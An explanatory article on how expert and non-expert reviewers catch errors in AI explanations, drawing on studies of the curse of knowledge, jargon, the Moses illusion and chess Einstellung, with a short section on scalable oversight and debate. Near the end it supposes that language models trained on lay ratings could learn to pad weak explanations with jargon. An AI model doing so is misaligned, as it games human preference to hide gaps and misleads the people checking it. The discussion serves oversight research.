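# When non-expert evaluators catch AI errors that domain experts miss

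## What it means for one evaluator to catch an error another misses

People check AI systems for errors to train a model, to measure how good it is, or to decide whether to act on its output. Experts in the subject catch more errors than non-experts in most tests, but non-experts sometimes catch errors that experts miss.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's responses, and that its projects can include more than ten thousand of them. Specialists cost more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists, and that experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. A company that can afford experts has a reason to hire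 non-experts as well only if they find errors that an all-expert panel would miss.

### Two errors in one explanation

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a patient can take the full dose of a drug. The system gives this explanation (the drug and the trial are invented):

> The patient is a 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. Her creatinine clearance is (140 − 70) × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.2), or about 49 mL per minute. That is above the cut-off of 45, so she can take the full dose. A 2019 trial also found the full dose safe in patients over 65 (link to the abstract).

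Creatinine clearance estimates how fast the kidneys filter the blood. The explanation uses a standard formula, the Cockcroft–Gault equation, but doesn't multiply the result by 0.85, as doctors do for women. With that adjustment, the figure is about 41, which is below the cut-off. A pharmacist would probably notice the omission at once, but a reader without the training could repeat the calculation as written, get 49 and find nothing wrong.

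Anyone who opens the link can see from the abstract that the participants were aged 18 to 60, so the trial provides no evidence about patients over 65. The pharmacist could see this too, but may already know from other studies that older people with healthy kidneys tolerate the drug. In that case, the pharmacist would think the sentence was true and see little reason to open the link.

An *error that needs domain knowledge*, such as the missing factor, is one that only someone who knows the facts or methods of the field can recognise. An *error visible in the text*, such as the misreported trial or a contradiction between two paragraphs, is one that a reader can find from the text and its cited sources without knowing the field. A *flawed explanation* has a false claim, an invalid or missing step, an internal contradiction, or a source that does not support it. Bad writing alone does not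 make an explanation flawed. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) scores language and content separately because AI text can read well and still be false.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen types of error that AI models make in medicine. Only some of its examples require medical knowledge to catch. One gives a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of the correct 130/80, and nothing in the sentence shows that the number is wrong. Another starts from a study of a drug in people with severe, treatment-resistant depression and concludes that it works for depression in general. An attentive reader who knows no medicine can fault that reasoning.

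The two kinds of error can also occur separately in practice. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put some 3,600 health questions to Google and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages support only 56.7% of the statements that cite them. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the pages it cited. The study's coders, who had no clinical training, could establish this by reading the pages, though the advice might still be sound. The coders could not establish whether an answer was medically right, so the researchers had an AI model grade the answers against checklists written by physicians. Accuracy on those checklists was unrelated to how well the statements matched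 their sources.

The missing relation in that last result may partly reflect an insensitive measure. Farrow and colleagues planted errors in AI answers and graded the answers with checklists from the same collection and two others. The scores often did not change, especially when the checklist writers could not have foreseen the error. Agnoli and colleagues also did not ask physicians to look for unsupported statements, so we don't know how many the physicians would have missed.

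The boundary between the two kinds of error also depends on the reader's tools. Anyone who looks up the Cockcroft–Gault equation will find the 0.85. For *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of right and wrong solutions for research on oversight, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 20 specialists, 17 with doctorates, to write flawed answers to hard science questions. The flaws were meant to be subtle enough to fool a person with limited training in biology, chemistry or physics, even one with a search engine and a calculator.

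### Expert in what, and compared with whom

A *domain expert* is a person with advanced training or long practice in the subject of the output, and a *non-expert* is a person without it. Both terms are relative to a subject, so the pharmacist is a domain expert on the dose and a non-expert on a tax return. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of the psychology, reports that superior performance in one field carries over very little to others.

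Expertise is also a matter of degree. Schunn and Nelson (2006) cite a classic study that used physics professors as experts and graduate students as novices, and another whose experts were undergraduates who had done well in an introductory course. Saying that experts missed an error would mean rather different things in these two studies.

Sometimes people labeled as experts lack the relevant expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a text is singular or plural. Native-speaking crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English language scored 68.5%, and those who did not scored 69.0%. Local students with a background in the subject scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The paper's explanation is that the recruitment platform probably never made clear that "expertise" meant linguistics. Comparing only the two groups of crowdworkers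 would have suggested that expertise makes no difference.

Larrick and Feiler include superior, repeatable performance in their definition of expertise, partly because credentials predict it poorly. In some early studies, practising clinical psychologists diagnosed no better than psychology students. A definition based on training and practice is looser, so some domain experts will turn out not to be good at the task, but a researcher or an employer can apply it before the test.

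Non-experts also differ from one another. A librarian who regularly checks references and a paid survey-taker are both non-experts in pharmacology, but the librarian has a skill directly relevant to the misreported trial. A statistician might have spotted the age range for other reasons. Larrick and Feiler suspect that some people are generally good at structuring a problem and looking for evidence against their own view, though such people would still not know which facts matter in a given field. They add that there has been little research on this. In one experiment they review, brief training in the law of large numbers improved people's statistical reasoning about a range of everyday decisions, which is some evidence that general skills can transfer.

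A non-expert may catch an error because they don't know the subject or because they know something else. Only the first kind of catch supports the idea that knowledge itself gets in the way, for instance through the curse of knowledge, the difficulty informed people have in setting aside what they know when they predict what others will understand. If the librarian caught the error by being good at references, the remedy may be to teach pharmacists to check references.

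### Counting what each evaluator finds

In a hypothetical set of 100 AI explanations, 20 are flawed and 80 are sound. A domain expert flags 14 of the flawed ones and 4 of the sound ones. A non-expert flags 8 of the flawed ones and 16 of the sound ones.

The *detection rate* is the share of flawed items that an evaluator marks as flawed. It is 70% (14 of 20) for the expert and 40% (8 of 20) for the non-expert. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that an evaluator marks as flawed. It is 5% (4 of 80) for the expert and 20% (16 of 80) for the non-expert. The two rates need to be read together, because a person who flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

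The expert is better on both. But the expert missed six flawed explanations, and we can't tell from these totals how many of the six the non-expert caught. Each row below is consistent with the totals.

| | Both catch | Only the expert | Only the non-expert | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Partial overlap | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Least possible overlap | 2 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

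An error that one evaluator finds and the others miss is a *unique catch*. In the top row, the non-expert has none. In the bottom row, the two people together find every flawed explanation. Each person's average isn't enough to tell the rows apart, so a study has to report who flagged which item.

Even an item-by-item record can mislead, because some flags are correct by luck. A person who flagged one explanation in five at random would hit, on average, about one of the expert's six misses. One contractor did in fact tell Cox about choosing between AI outputs at random, or picking the worst on purpose. A flag is better evidence of a catch if the evaluator also says what is wrong. Recchia and colleagues make this point in *FindTheFlaws*, complaining that most oversight research has tested whether judges reject a bad answer, and seldom whether they find the error in it. If the pharmacist rejects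 the dosing explanation for the missing factor and the librarian rejects it for the trial, a count of rejected explanations would show only that they agreed, even though each caught an error the other missed.

Somebody, usually a group of experts, also has to decide which 20 explanations are flawed. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), pairs of people with three to five years of programming experience judged 1,756 AI explanations of software fixes, and a third person helped settle doubts and disagreements. They found 69.3% of the explanations incorrect, and the work took 178 hours. Experts do not always agree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that AI models labelled consistently, and 60% of the time on texts the models disagreed about. For 97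 of the 319 difficult medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, neither of the two clinicians who answered chose the answer in the official key.

Scoring evaluators against a key written by experts creates a bias against catches that only non-experts make. If every expert who writes the key overlooks an error in an explanation, the key lists that explanation as sound, and a non-expert who flags the error is scored as raising a false alarm instead of making a unique catch. Researchers can avoid this by planting the errors themselves, as Farrow and colleagues did, but planted errors may not resemble the ones AI systems make on their own.

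### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that non-experts are better on average is about rates, so assessing it requires both groups' detection and false alarm rates on the same explanations. The claim is false in the example above.

Non-experts may still find some errors that experts miss. Showing this requires the item-by-item record, a statement of which error each person found, and an answer key that does not depend on the experts being tested. One well-documented case is enough to establish it, so it is more useful to ask how many such catches there are and of what kind. It also helps to include more than one expert in the study. A second pharmacist would also catch some of the first one's misses, and a catch that any second reviewer would have made is little evidence about non-experts in particular.

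Showing that adding a non-expert improves a panel takes still more evidence. Even if the non-expert in the example caught all six errors the expert missed, they also raised 16 false alarms, and someone has to spend time on each one. The result also depends on how the panel combines its members' opinions. If two experts and a non-expert decide by majority vote, an error that only the non-expert saw goes through. The evidence therefore has to cover the panel's final decisions, the consequences of false alarms and missed errors, and what the same money would have achieved if spent differently, such as on another expert.

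### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Many studies report accuracy, the share of all items that a person judges correctly. In the example, the expert is right about 90 explanations and the non-expert about 72. Someone who always agreed with the AI without reading anything would be right about 80, because 80 of the 100 explanations are sound. That person would score eight points higher than the non-expert without catching a single error. The non-expert caught eight flawed explanations but also raised 16 false alarms. Whether catching those eight is worth the false alarms depends on the stakes, and the accuracy score shows neither number. The problem gets worse as the AI improves, since blindly agreeing with a system that is right 99% of the time scores 99%.

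*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that came close to this case. In it, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants knew that the AI model was right most of the time, and its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by simply taking the model's answer. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones that matter for catching errors, but showed no significant gain overall.

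### Judges who know less than the system

Recchia and colleagues ran that test as research on *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can judge AI systems that know more or can do more than they can. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 used it to mean making good use of limited human oversight, and to Bowman and colleagues, who in 2022 used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the practical worry is that companies train models on people's judgements, which may be scarce or come from people less capable than the model. Proposed remedies include debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading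 AI company using such a method in production.

Even a domain expert may know less than the AI system being evaluated, so hiring a better-qualified judge is not a complete solution. Many of the proposed methods break a hard task into smaller ones for people to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that these methods assume one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, but that on hard research questions experts will still disagree about some pieces. If only one person judges each piece, an error that person misses can end up in the final answer.

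## Experiments on how experts and laypeople judge explanations

The main theoretical reason to expect domain experts to miss some errors comes from research on how knowing something changes a person's view of what others know. Other experiments test what makes weak explanations look good to laypeople. None of this work tested people checking AI output, so it can suggest where each group might go wrong, but not how often.

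### Predicting what less informed people think

Economic models often assume that better-informed people can work out what less-informed people will think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested that assumption in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* and coined the term "curse of knowledge".

In one experiment, 51 business students at the Wharton School first read a financial report on each of eight little-known companies, with earnings per share up to 1979. The students predicted each company's 1980 earnings and received a dollar for every prediction within 10% of the true figure. Other students then saw the same reports with the true 1980 figure filled in. They had to estimate the first group's average prediction, so they would do best to ignore the true figure.

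They didn't manage to. Their estimates tended to fall between what the first group had predicted and what the company had really earned. Camerer and colleagues measured the bias with an index:

(estimate − uninformed group's average prediction) ÷ (true figure − uninformed group's average prediction)

The index is 0 if the informed person sets the extra knowledge aside completely and 1 if they assume everyone else has it too. For example, if the first group predicted $3.40 on average and the company earned $3.60, an informed student who guesses that the first group said $3.50 has an index of 0.5.

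Of the informed students, 32 made their estimates alone and earned a dollar for each one that came within 10%. Thirteen of them learned the right answer after every guess, which made no difference to the bias. Another 18 worked in two markets of nine, where they traded certificates that paid out the first group's average prediction. A trader who let the true figure influence the price could lose money to one who didn't. After trading, the bias was about half as large as among the students who worked alone, but the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The paper charts the bias for each company and gives no overall average, but its analysis of the market prices ruled out a bias at either extreme, 0 or 1.

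As a control, another 31 students estimated the first group's predictions without seeing the true figures, and their guesses scattered evenly around the right answer. People who had seen the figures therefore did worse because of that knowledge, not because of the task itself.

One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how this might happen. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would probably matter less in 1980. A reader who doesn't know the 1980 figure has no particular reason to pick out that sentence, but to a reader who does, it looks like an obvious clue that everybody would have used. This part of the study comes closest to checking an explanation, because the informed reader finds more in the text than the text alone conveys.

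These students had one extra number, though, and were no more expert than the people whose predictions they were estimating. The size of the bias also seems to depend on the task. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told students a story in which a girl moves her sister's violin without the sister knowing. Students who knew the violin's new location were more likely to expect the sister to look there. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the test in seven experiments with large samples. They could not reproduce the result reliably and estimated that the true effect was less than half the original size.

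According to OpenSesame, a company that sells online training, a 1999 experiment by Pamela Hinds asked people of varying skill to predict how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would take to learn tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert the predictor, the more they underestimated the time.

### Teachers and the expert blind spot

Teachers have more practice than most experts at thinking about beginners, so they are a harder test. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, asked 67 mathematics teachers to rank problems by how hard their students would find them. Some problems used the same mathematics in different forms. One told a story about a waiter who works six hours, makes $66 in tips and ends up with $81.90, and asked for the hourly wage. Another put the same relationship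 in words without the story ("Starting with some number, if I multiply it by 6..."). A third was the bare equation, x · 6 + 66 = 81.90.

The researchers compared the rankings with the results of two samples of high school students who had taken or were just finishing a year of algebra.

| Form of the algebra problem | Teachers' average ranking | Correct, first sample (76 students) | Correct, second sample (171 students) |
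|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | Easiest | 37% | 29% |
| Story | Middle | 59% | 60% |
| Words without a story | Hardest | 54% | 48% |

The teachers expected the equation to be the easiest form, but it was the hardest. Students often solved the story problem by working backwards, subtracting the tips from the total and dividing by six, which requires no algebra. In the first sample, 30% of students wrote nothing when given the equation. Thirty-five mathematics education researchers, who ranked a shorter set of problems, also tended to rate the equation easiest among the algebra problems.

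The teachers knew that algebra would be harder than arithmetic, and their overall ranking had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the students' results (1 would be a perfect match). But it matched the order of topics in their textbooks even better, at 0.87. Perhaps they had absorbed that order from the textbooks, in which case the mistake has little to do with how much mathematics they knew.

Two later papers bear on that doubt. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, tested 105 elementary, middle and high school teachers. The middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics after leaving school, ranked the problems quite accurately, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with zero for the high school teachers. The paper attributes the gap to an *expert blind spot*, a tendency for people with advanced knowledge of a subject to misjudge what beginners find hard. The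 two groups also taught different students from different books, so the comparison alone can't show that knowledge was the cause. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, studied 48 trainee teachers. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems, whichever training programme they were in. This makes it harder to explain the effect by differences in teaching jobs, but the trainees were not randomly assigned to study more or less mathematics, so this study can't show that knowledge was the cause either.

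Experience with beginners may help experts judge what beginners find difficult. In *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers*, Hellmann and Nückles (2013) had 34 trainee teachers and 13 experienced ones solve ninth-grade problems and then estimate how many students in a class of 30 would get each one right. The two groups were about equally good at the problems. The trainees overestimated the students' success rate by 16 percentage points on ordinary problems and by 7 on versions redesigned to be easier for beginners. The experienced teachers' estimates were 6 points too high on the ordinary problems and 1 point too low on the redesigned ones, and neither error was statistically distinguishable from zero. The study was small and the difference between the groups was not significant, but the results fit the idea that people who know a subject well can also learn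 how it looks to someone who doesn't.

Researchers disagree about why the bias arises. Hellmann and Nückles favour anchoring, in which people start from how hard they found the task and adjust too little. Consistent with this, the teachers in their study gave estimates that followed their own sense of difficulty much more closely than the students' results. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, which reports four experiments with trivia questions, attributes the bias more to a lack of useful cues. People who have just learned an answer have little to help them judge which questions a novice would find hard.

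### From a wrong prediction to a missed error

Suppose an AI system tells a patient, "You take a statin, so avoid grapefruit juice." Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol. Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme that breaks down some statins, so these can build up in the blood, but it hardly affects others. The advice depends on which statin the patient takes, but the explanation leaves this out.

The argument that a pharmacist might miss this goes as follows.

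1. The explanation leaves out a step: grapefruit juice interferes with some statins, and the patient takes one of those.
2. The pharmacist has used this knowledge so often that it comes to mind while they are reading.
3. The pharmacist doesn't notice that the step came from memory and was not on the page.
4. The pharmacist therefore judges the explanation complete.

A layperson can't fill in the second step from their own knowledge. They may well ask what grapefruit has to do with it, and answering properly would require mentioning the different kinds of statin.

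Some evidence supports the second step. Nathan and colleagues cite studies in which people thought aloud while solving problems. Novices worked through the steps deliberately and could report them afterwards, while experts did some steps automatically and had less to report.

The best evidence for the third step is the Diamond Shamrock kind of mistake, in which people who already know a conclusion think they would have learned it from the text. Elizabeth Newton's 1990 experiment is a purer example. She asked people to tap out well-known songs while others tried to name them. With the melody in mind, the tappers overestimated how many songs the listeners would recognise from the taps alone.

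The argument is weakest between the third step and the fourth. Camerer, Hinds and the studies of teachers all measured predictions about other people. Participants didn't have to judge whether a text was complete, and a person can be bad at one of these tasks and good at the other. A teacher who wrongly believes that students find equations easy can still mark an equation correctly, and can take off points for missing working even though they know what it should have been. A bias index of 0.5 doesn't translate into any particular share of missed errors.

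Knowledge can also help a reader notice an omission, because a reader usually has to know a step to see that it is missing. In the dosing example, a pharmacist notices the missing factor of 0.85 because they know the formula and because leaving the factor out gives the wrong dose. In the grapefruit example, the pharmacist expects the advice, and nothing on the page conflicts with what they know. The argument is therefore most plausible for omissions that leave a familiar and reasonable-looking conclusion in place. Some of these omissions are harmless, but others matter a good deal because the expert fills in a step that is usually true and is false in this case, as it would be for a patient on one of the other statins.

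To test the link better, researchers need to observe people as they read, as in research on mathematicians who fill gaps in proofs and on experts who overlook a false word in their own field.

### Experts who could not explain as much as they thought

Experts who fill gaps in an explanation may sometimes only feel that they know the missing step. The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Many people, for example, think they know how a toilet works until they try to explain it. When people try to write out a full explanation, they usually notice the gaps and then rate their understanding lower.

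Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, examined whether people who know a field are better judges of how well they can explain it. People with more expertise were more confident that they could explain a wide variety of topics, but the limits of their understanding surprised them when they had to give full explanations.

The first of the three experiments covered what Fisher and Keil call passive expertise, meaning familiarity with topics that people haven't specialised in. Education helped here, and the more educated participants judged their own ability accurately. In the second experiment, on topics from people's own area of concentrated study, even the more educated participants overrated themselves. In the third, Fisher and Keil looked for the reason and found that people failed to recognise how much detailed information they had forgotten since learning it.

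This would produce a different kind of missed error from the one in the grapefruit example. A pharmacist who fills the gap correctly has at least checked the conclusion against something true, but one who studied the enzymes 20 years ago might read the same sentence, feel able to explain it, and move on without filling the gap. Asking pharmacists to write down the missing step would distinguish the two cases.

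Evaluators might become more careful after trying to explain something, even if it is unrelated to what they are judging. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that when people try to explain one phenomenon, they also become less sure that they understand unrelated ones, and it discusses explanation as a way to correct overconfidence without confrontation.

It is unclear how far the finding applies to professional reviewers. People who use a subject's details at work every week have less chance to forget them than people who only studied it. Fisher and Keil also measured what people thought of their own explanations, and someone who overrates those could still be good at finding flaws in another person's.

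### Why jargon makes a weak explanation more satisfying

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants to find out when technical language makes an explanation seem better to people who don't understand it.

The researchers started with circular explanations, which restate the thing to be explained. Some sweets give off light when crushed, and one group read this explanation: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Others read a version that added colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves" but still didn't explain why crushing a sweet would cause any of this. The added jargon raised the average satisfaction rating from about 2.8 to 3.5. When jargon replaced ordinary words without lengthening the explanation, the rating still rose by 0.4, although people found that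 version harder to understand.

The complete explanation described how crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, and how the discharge leads to visible light. People gave complete explanations in plain language an average rating of 4.4. Adding jargon made no clear difference to that rating, while replacing ordinary words with jargon lowered it. Both changes made the explanation harder to understand. Jargon narrowed the difference between ratings of good and empty explanations, but laypeople could still tell them apart.

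Cruz and Lombrozo propose that the effect occurs because people assume the unfamiliar term contains the missing reason. One of their examples is the claim that burning scented candles can change "base excision repair mechanisms" and so lead to bladder cancer. A reader who has never heard of these mechanisms may assume that they connect candles to cancer in a way an expert could explain.

Several of the experiments tested this account. Participants reported fewer gaps in a circular explanation when it contained jargon. This also happened when the researchers made up the technical terms, for instance by changing "hydrolysis" to "dryholysis", so participants can't have been relying on knowledge of the words. Jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, but it didn't make the complete ones more satisfying, so an impression of expertise is not enough to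 explain the result.

The two experiments that tried to counteract the effect are the most useful for anyone designing a review process. In one, participants had to answer a follow-up question that only the complete explanation would have let them answer. In the other, they had to write their own explanation of the phenomenon. Both tasks roughly halved the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations. In the writing experiment, the gap in satisfaction between the versions with and without jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

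Whether or not they had read jargon, participants underestimated how good others would find the explanations they wrote. Cruz and Lombrozo had expected those who read jargon to overestimate this. Fewer than a quarter of the explanations people wrote after reading jargon kept any of it, but new readers rated those higher than explanations by people who had seen no jargon, so the effect can pass from one writer to the next.

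Like the experts, the participants did a different task from a checker's. They rated how satisfying an explanation was, and a person can find an explanation satisfying without being willing to approve it. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that the response may even be reasonable, because people treat a technical term as a placeholder for something that experts understand. Jargon also made participants more inclined to defer to experts. It is sensible for a layperson on a review panel to react to jargon by asking for an expert, but reacting by ticking "correct" lets the error through.

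### Irrelevant neuroscience

Cruz and Lombrozo built on earlier experiments that decorated explanations with brain science. In one that included experts, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychology findings, each with a good or bad explanation. Some explanations also mentioned brain regions or brain scans, which added nothing to the logic.

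One of the findings was the curse of knowledge. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. The neuroscience version of the bad explanation added references to brain scans and circuits in the frontal lobe.

Everyone rated the good explanations above the bad ones. People with no training in neuroscience also rated explanations higher when the brain was mentioned, especially the bad explanations. Students on a neuroscience course made the same mistake, so a little knowledge of the field did not prevent it. The neuroscience experts did not make this mistake. If anything, the irrelevant material annoyed them, and they rated good explanations lower when it was included.

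Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) repeated the test on college students and again found that superfluous neuroscience made both good and bad explanations more appealing. Pictures of brain scans had no further effect, which suggests that the text caused the increase in appeal.

The experts' results are evidence against any broad claim that experts overlook gaps. A circular explanation gives no reason, and specialists marked it down even though they could probably have thought of one themselves. Such explanations may be easy for experts to reject. The grapefruit advice is different because it gives a reason that experts accept in many cases.

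### What the studies predict about errors

If the argument about experts is right, experts should miss omissions, mainly when the conclusion is familiar and the missing step is one they use all the time. Laypeople should miss errors stated in technical language and catch more of them when the same explanation is in plain words. The prediction about laypeople is better supported, because Cruz and Lombrozo asked people directly about gaps in a text and found that changing the wording changed the answers. The prediction about experts still depends on a step that no experiment described here has tested.

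Jargon could become a bigger problem if AI developers train their systems on what people like. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that language models could pick up people's preference for jargon and use it by default. They did not test any model for this, but training on laypeople's ratings would reward it.

Both weaknesses can affect the same explanation. A pharmacist might accept "You take a statin, so avoid grapefruit juice", where a layperson would ask why. If the explanation also includes "because of CYP3A4 inhibition", the layperson may assume that this answers the question. CYP3A4 is the enzyme that the juice blocks, so the pharmacist sees a correct term and a familiar conclusion. Both may now accept the explanation even though it doesn't specify which statin the patient takes.

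## Experiments on errors that experts overlook in their own field

Experts sometimes overlook errors in their own subject even when they know the fact that contradicts them. That alone does not justify adding a non-expert, who may overlook the same error or be unable to recognise it. Most experiments show only that experts miss errors. In a few, people with less knowledge did better, but most of those tasks did not closely resemble checking an explanation.

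### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", although in the Bible Noah takes them. Erickson and Mattson described this effect in 1981, and psychologists call it the *Moses illusion*. It is the best-known example of *knowledge neglect*, in which a person has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it.

Ignorance explains very little of the effect. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) cites an experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach in which 200 people answered trivia questions, some of them faulty, and then took a test on the facts behind the questions. They fell for the faulty questions 54% of the time. Excluding cases where the person got the underlying fact wrong on the test lowered the figure only to 52%.

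The wrong word has to resemble the right one. Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Bible, and people are much less likely to miss the error if the question names Nixon instead. One explanation is that readers check whether a sentence roughly fits what they remember, and look more closely only if the fit is poor. This is usually good enough for understanding a sentence, but readers can miss a wrong word that is similar to the right one.

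A pharmacist who fills in a missing step about grapefruit juice uses their knowledge without noticing, whereas someone who overlooks "Moses" in place of "Noah" in a question about the ark fails to use theirs. In both cases, the reader may judge a better text than the one on the page.

Beucler and colleagues also studied what people sense when they miss the error. Participants first had to answer quickly while a second task took up some of their attention, and then had unlimited time to reconsider. Some spotted the error straight away. Those who missed it were less confident than they were on sound questions, even in their first answers. An evaluator who approves a flawed explanation may therefore have some doubt about it, which a form offering only "correct" and "incorrect" would not record.

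### Specialists answering questions about their own subject

The trivia questions covered things that most people know. Specialists have met the facts of their field many more times, so they might be immune there. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested this with graduate students in biology and history. The students answered questions from both fields and watched for errors in them. One question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (The forty-niners went to California for gold.)

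Each group served as the non-experts for the other group's subject. Students fell for fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they still missed some, even when Cantor and Marsh printed the errors in bold and underlined them, so they probably hadn't just skipped the wrong words. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge a statement by shortcuts instead of retrieving the fact from memory.

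The experiment is good evidence that specialists overlook errors they have the knowledge to catch, but it doesn't support the idea that non-experts are better at catching them. The comparison between the groups doesn't show whether a biologist ever caught a history error that a historian missed. Non-experts could also catch only some of these errors, because a biologist who has never heard of the forty-niners has no reason to question the mention of oil.

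The same would be true of many errors in AI output. Suppose an AI system warns that ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, can cause hypokalaemia (too little potassium in the blood), when they can actually cause hyperkalaemia (too much). A pharmacist who expects a warning about potassium might read past the wrong word. A layperson would probably miss the error too, unless they compared the warning with a source.

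*Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) varied the share of questions that contained an error, and found that people caught a larger share of the errors when errors were more common. If the same applies to people who check AI output, they will catch a smaller share of the errors as AI systems make fewer of them. The experiment did not compare experts with non-experts, so it can't show which group's detection rate would fall more.

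### A gorilla in the lung scans

A well-known experiment in radiology showed that experts can miss something obvious. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. According to Radiology Today, the radiologists examined five chest CT scans with an average of ten nodules each. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla in the last scan, and 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report it.

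Drew and colleagues also gave the task to 25 people with no medical training, and none of them reported the gorilla. They did no better than the radiologists and perhaps slightly worse, although with so few people the difference could be chance. This comparison weakens the case for citing the result as a warning about experts, as people often do.

Both groups probably missed the gorilla because they were looking for nodules. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, failing to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. Radiologists don't need to find gorillas, but Drew later led a study at the University of Utah with a more realistic target, and according to Radiology Today, even experienced radiologists looking for one abnormality could completely miss another.

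This is a reason to give the members of a review panel different things to look for. If one pharmacist checks doses and a second checks references, the second may catch a misreported trial that the first missed. The gorilla experiment gives no reason to think that the second person also needs to be a non-expert.

### Chess players and the familiar solution

Experts may also miss something because they have already thought of an answer that works. A *mental set*, or *Einstellung*, is a tendency to stick with a familiar method when a better one is available. In an experiment by Abraham Luchins (1942), people solved five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same method. The next two puzzles could be solved by that method or a much shorter one, but more than 80% of people didn't notice the shorter one. The puzzle after that could be solved only by the shorter method, and 64% failed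 it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the five practice puzzles.

Here the less experienced group clearly did better, but the experience consisted of five puzzles, which is too few to make anyone an expert. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested chess players to find out whether the same thing happens to people with years of practice.

Bilalić and colleagues showed 34 strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The smothered mate, a queen sacrifice that all young players learn, took five moves. A less familiar win took three. Players who missed the shorter win then saw a nearly identical position in which a bishop had moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. The researchers also gave this second position to weaker players.

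| Players | Found the three-move win when the smothered mate was also possible | Found it when the smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not tested |
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (well above average) | – | 63% |
| Class B (above average) | – | 13% |
| Class C (average) | – | 0% |

All the strong players who at first missed the three-move win found it once the familiar solution, a smothered mate, was no longer possible. Every strong player was therefore capable of finding the win, but the familiar solution had kept some from seeing it. Bilalić and colleagues estimated that this effect lowered performance by about three standard deviations of skill, which is the gap between a Candidate Master and an average rated player.

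This comparison is between experts on the harder position and weaker players on the easier one, so it doesn't show that an average player could have matched or beaten the Candidate Masters. When Bilalić and colleagues gave the harder position to several players below Candidate Master, all of them missed the three-move win. The non-experts did equally badly or worse at every level, and the best experts did best.

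A second experiment used positions more like those in ordinary games and asked only for the best move. On four of the problems, the success rate was 92% for Grandmasters and International Masters together, 69% for Masters and 35% for Candidate Masters. Some weaker players also tried these problems and solved a few, but did far worse than the Candidate Masters. On an easier fifth problem, all the experts found the best move, but most of the average players didn't.

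Strong players also don't expect the effect. After seeing both solutions to the smothered mate problem, twelve of them predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, which looks like another case of the curse of knowledge. One of the twelve said that no Master would miss it, but nine of the eleven Masters did.

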